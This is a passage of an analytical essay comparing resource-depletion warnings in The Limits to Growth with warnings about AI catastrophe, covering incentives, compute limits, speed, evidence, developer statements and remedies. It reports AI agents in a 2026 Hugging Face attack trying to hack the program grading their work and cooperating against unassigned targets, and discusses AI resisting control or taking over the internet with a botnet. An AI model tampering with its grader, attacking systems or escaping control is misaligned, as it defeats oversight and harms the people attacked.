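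## Where resource limits and AI catastrophe differ

Resource depletion and AI catastrophe differ in the nature of the limit and in other ways. Some of these differences weaken the argument of critics who cite *The Limits to Growth* (1972) as a failed alarm, and others weaken the argument of people who cite it as a precedent for worrying about AI.

Few writers compare the two warnings directly. Ben Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, sees the same pattern in both, in which intellectuals show that something could destroy civilisation in principle and others then leap to the claim that it will happen soon. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, also treats AI as the latest in a series of panics and calls the threat "nonsense with no basis in fact". The ecologist Salvador Pueyo instead thinks that both dangers are real and come from the same economic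 system. None of the three goes through the differences one by one, so the judgements below about which side each difference hurts are original analysis unless attributed to a named writer.

### A depleted stock and a system with goals

An ore body gets poorer as people mine it, but it does nothing to stop them from finding more ore or using something else. The AI systems people worry about might resist attempts to control them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, notes that during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents also tried to hack into the program that graded their work. If engineers block one route to a goal, such a system may look for another.

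This difference weakens the critics' use of the report, because people's good record of overcoming scarcity is little evidence of how they would do against an opponent that adapts. It also weakens the case for treating the report as a precedent, because a finite stock that people use at a steady rate must run out, whereas rapid growth in AI's capability does not show that its goals will be harmful.

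Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, connects the two dangers without assuming that anyone gives an AI the wrong goals. In his thought experiment, AI does what companies want, and no government restrains the market. Companies grow mainly from the earnings they keep, which for the whole economy are:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − wear of capital − taxes

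Companies that keep more of their revenue grow faster and displace the rest. Competition therefore pushes wages down to what workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines replace them. It then pushes down payments to owners too, because a company that pays its owners nothing can outgrow one that pays them. AI also takes over the work of senior managers. Eventually companies mostly produce what other companies need for investment, and growth continues without benefiting anyone.

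The thought experiment shows that AI could do great harm while working as intended, but only if there are almost no political limits. Governments do impose some limits. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. Pueyo expects governments to lose this power as societies come to depend on automated companies. He may be right, but his equation does not support this claim about politics.

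### Prices and competition

Simon argued that when copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives buyers a reason to look for substitutes. No price rises in this way as AI systems get harder to control. A company that releases a risky model early wins customers, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma.

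An example with invented numbers shows how the dilemma works. Two companies split a market worth 100 equally if they move at the same speed. If only one races ahead, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each company that races adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each company 200. The table shows one company's average result.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 50 | −10 |
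| Company races | 70 | 10 |

Each company earns 20 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 10 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both went slowly. If the disaster would cost each company 500, going slowly earns it 10 more, whatever its rival does. The incentive to race therefore depends on how much the company itself expects to lose, and it cannot lose more than it is worth, however many other people suffer.

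A model of two competing countries, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, gives a similar result. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the country that is behind in the model stops racing to catch up when it takes the danger more seriously, not when it has fewer chips.

Competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Accidents also set companies back, as OpenAI's pauses showed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) discusses a growth model in which people notice the risk of extinction rising and spend more on safety until it falls, unless something such as poor coordination stops them.

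These forces work only on dangers that people notice in time. Prices helped to keep minerals from running out, but nothing comparable would correct a hidden fault in an AI system. This is the strongest reason not to apply the critics' lesson from minerals to AI. The difference does not weaken the report as a precedent for people who rely on its pollution runs, because pollution also has no price unless governments set one.

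### Shortages that slow AI

In World3's standard run, shortages cause the decline, but a shortage of electricity or memory chips would slow the AI growth that people fear. Hagens's view that energy limits will arrive first depends on how much those limits would slow that growth.

Chips are only one source of AI progress. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the computing power of the world's AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms grows 3-fold. Together, they double effective computing power every 3.6 months. If the stock of chips stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective computing power would still double every 7.6 months, about half as fast.

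The true effect could be larger, since researchers need chips for their experiments. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues, however, that abundant AI researchers could speed up software progress considerably without a matching increase in computing power. Anthropic says that AI could design its own successors "given enough compute".

Pueyo thinks that scarce materials could limit the number of intelligent machines without limiting how capable they become. He compares them to an ecosystem that has reached its limits, where total growth stalls but species that process more information often replace the others. He also suggests that scarcity could keep human workers competitive, because people, unlike today's machines, are made of common elements that nature recycles. These comparisons are suggestive, but they aren't evidence.

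The technology may also have limits. Age of Transformation's *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information* argues that AI is improving rapidly only in an extremely narrow domain, and that the present approach is nearing its limits. However, Epoch AI's index was still rising at a steady rate in 2026.

Physical limits make the report a weaker precedent, but this helps critics less than they might expect. Someone who agrees with Simon that people will always find more energy and materials has one less reason to think that AI will stall.

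### Speed and severity

In the worked example, industrial capital shrinks by at most 6 percent a year, a rate that would halve it in about 11 years. People would have time to see the decline and argue about what to do. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

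*The Economics of p(doom)* borrows a distinction between decisive risk, a sudden catastrophe, and accumulative risk, in which people lose their influence bit by bit. Accumulative risk resembles World3, so *The Limits to Growth* is a better precedent for people who fear a slow loss of control than for those who fear a sudden attack. Sudden catastrophe also weakens the critics' comparison, because minerals and population changed slowly enough for people to adapt, and people might not have time to adapt to a sudden catastrophe.

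The worst outcomes also differ. Collapse in World3 leaves survivors, and so does collapse in Tainter's sense, which Butterick quotes as the "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Landau-Taylor argues that societies survive enormous losses. The Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki passed their prewar populations in about a decade.

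That history is a good reason to doubt that a famine or an oil shortage would end civilisation, but it doesn't show that people would recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. World3 also contains no path to extinction, so its runs don't support the claim that AI could kill everyone. Killing everyone is much harder than killing many people, and those who warn of it have to explain how it would happen.

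### Models, experiments and incidents

Researchers can compare World3 with fifty years of statistics, although the data do not yet test the decline it projects. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has no model of this kind. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented discussion with bold but often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of catastrophe.

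There is direct evidence for part of the mechanism in the AI argument. In the Hugging Face attack, agents cooperated against targets that nobody had given them, so the CSIS commentator's "no basis in fact" is now too strong. But nobody was hurt, and the step from this incident to a catastrophe rests on Amodei's inference that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. The key question is whether developers can remove such faults faster than capability grows.

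Evidence on that question should improve as AI does. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Current models do show it, but the danger comes at the same time as the evidence. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters".

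The evidence about AI risk has little in common with the evidence from World3, so critics cannot dismiss it by pointing to World3's faults, and advocates cannot use World3's numbers to make the case for AI risk look more precise.

### Warnings from the developers

*The Limits to Growth* came from academics who ran no mines or factories, whereas many recent warnings about AI come from people who build it. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

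The employees who signed the statement are a small minority of their companies' staff. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The count is weak evidence of what the others think, and many senior researchers signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

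In his September essay, Amodei went further and called for slowing the pace now, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Critics reply that developers gain from such warnings. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says costly rules would stifle new companies and protect established ones like Anthropic. It also doubts that the proposed evaluators would be independent, because Anthropic will pay one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a stock market listing. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for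 an AI pause self-serving* welcomes the appeal but does not want companies to be the only judges of the risks they create.

These objections have some force. Self-interest would lead a large company to ask for rules that bind everyone, as Amodei does, but it explains less well why a company would slow itself down. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports Amodei saying that Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks to add safeguards. The delay is modest, about a third of the time in which AI time horizons double. Some people who agree with him have nothing to sell. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws said coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

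The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) uses a closer precedent than *The Limits to Growth*. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of fake news, impersonation and spam. The model now looks primitive, and the article remarks that it "didn't destroy civilization", though OpenAI had not said that it would. The example shows that developers can be too cautious about a particular model, which is a reason to ask them for evidence.

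AI developers know their systems better than the MIT team knew mining, so critics cannot treat both groups as outsiders misjudging an industry. But AI companies' warnings can also advertise the power of their products, and the MIT team had no such product. People who cite the report as a precedent therefore cannot claim that AI companies are as independent as the team was.

### Remedies and the cost of a mistake

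The 1972 advice, which *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) summarises as zero growth, applied to the whole world. Proposals for AI would directly restrict a few companies, but they differ widely. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Digi24 describes as a period of 60 to 90 days in which advanced models could not improve their own abilities autonomously. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". More than 50,000 people have signed a letter, quoted in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, that demands a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

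Delaying AI could also lead to more deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 66 million people die each year, or 8 in every 1,000. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 6.6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.08 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be 0.4 percentage points. Whether a delay lowers the risk at all depends on what researchers do with the time.

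Enforcement may be harder for AI than for population. Governments can count births, and they can count missiles by satellite, but nobody outside a data centre can see whether its computers are training a new model or answering questions about recipes, as the New Indian Express columnist puts it. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also says that the scale of AI's computing infrastructure makes a slowdown harder to monitor or enforce. Governments may not want a slowdown anyway. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the idea, and China's leader called Amodei's appeal a "Cold War playbook".

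Pueyo proposes one remedy for both dangers, a move from competition and growth to cooperation and sufficiency, which its supporters call degrowth. He hopes the rich will support it because AI threatens to replace them too. In 2026 some of the richest people in the AI industry did ask for restraint, but they wanted to slow AI to keep its benefits, not to end growth. Many of them also expect the danger within a few years, and changing the values of the whole economy would take much longer.

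Ignoring the 1972 advice to end growth left most people better off. Critics cannot use this to justify ignoring warnings about AI, because a limited slowdown would give up far less than ending growth would have. An indefinite ban is closer to the 1972 advice. The greater the benefits of AI, the more such a ban would give up, and the less *The Limits to Growth* helps the case for it.

### Climate change and engineered pandemics

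Climate change and engineered pandemics share features with both sides of the comparison, so they test which differences matter.

| | Resource limits in World3 | Climate change | Engineered pandemic | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Depletion | Build-up of gases | Germ that spreads and evolves | Systems that may pursue goals |
| Price signal | Yes, for minerals | Only if governments set one | None | None |
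| Effect of material shortages | Cause the harm | Would cut emissions | Little | Slow development |
| Speed | Decades | Decades or longer | Weeks to months | Days to decades |
| Worst case | Collapse with survivors | Severe harm with survivors | Possibly extinction | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Evidence | Model and long statistics | Physics and long measurements | Natural pandemics | Theory, experiments, incidents |
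| Main remedy | End material growth | Replace fossil fuels | Secure laboratories | Restrict advanced AI |

The warning about climate change resembles the 1972 warning in most respects. In both cases, outside academics described a slow build-up with global causes and an expensive remedy. The world has warmed as predicted, so a warning can resemble *The Limits to Growth* and still be true. Landau-Taylor accepts that warming of several degrees is a real problem but says the popular belief that it will make the planet uninhabitable is baseless. A warning about AI could likewise be right about accidents but wrong about extinction.

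The success of climate warnings does not show that AI warnings are right either. A philosophy student argues in *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* that climate scientists deserve more trust than AI researchers, whose warnings resemble religious prophecies. But a claim can resemble prophecy and still be true, so the resemblance is weak evidence. The better reason to trust climate scientists more is that they can measure greenhouse gases and warming, while nobody can yet measure how close an AI system is to escaping control.

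Engineered pandemics are closer to AI than resource limits are, because the harm could be sudden, spread by itself and be permanent. Landau-Taylor lists them among the fears that never gripped the public, partly because they do not fit the story of an industrial civilisation destroyed by its own hubris, so public demand for stories of doom cannot explain why experts worry about them. The case for securing laboratories rests on known biology and a modest cost, and does not depend on a growth curve or forecast date. People who want safeguards on AI could make the same kind of case without citing *The Limits to Growth*.

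The two dangers also overlap. Amodei includes bioterrorism among the risks of AI, and the first level of his plan for cooperation with China is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions better security at biological laboratories as one use for the time gained by a slowdown. Governments can start improving that security without waiting for a slowdown, and it would be useful even if AI never became dangerous.
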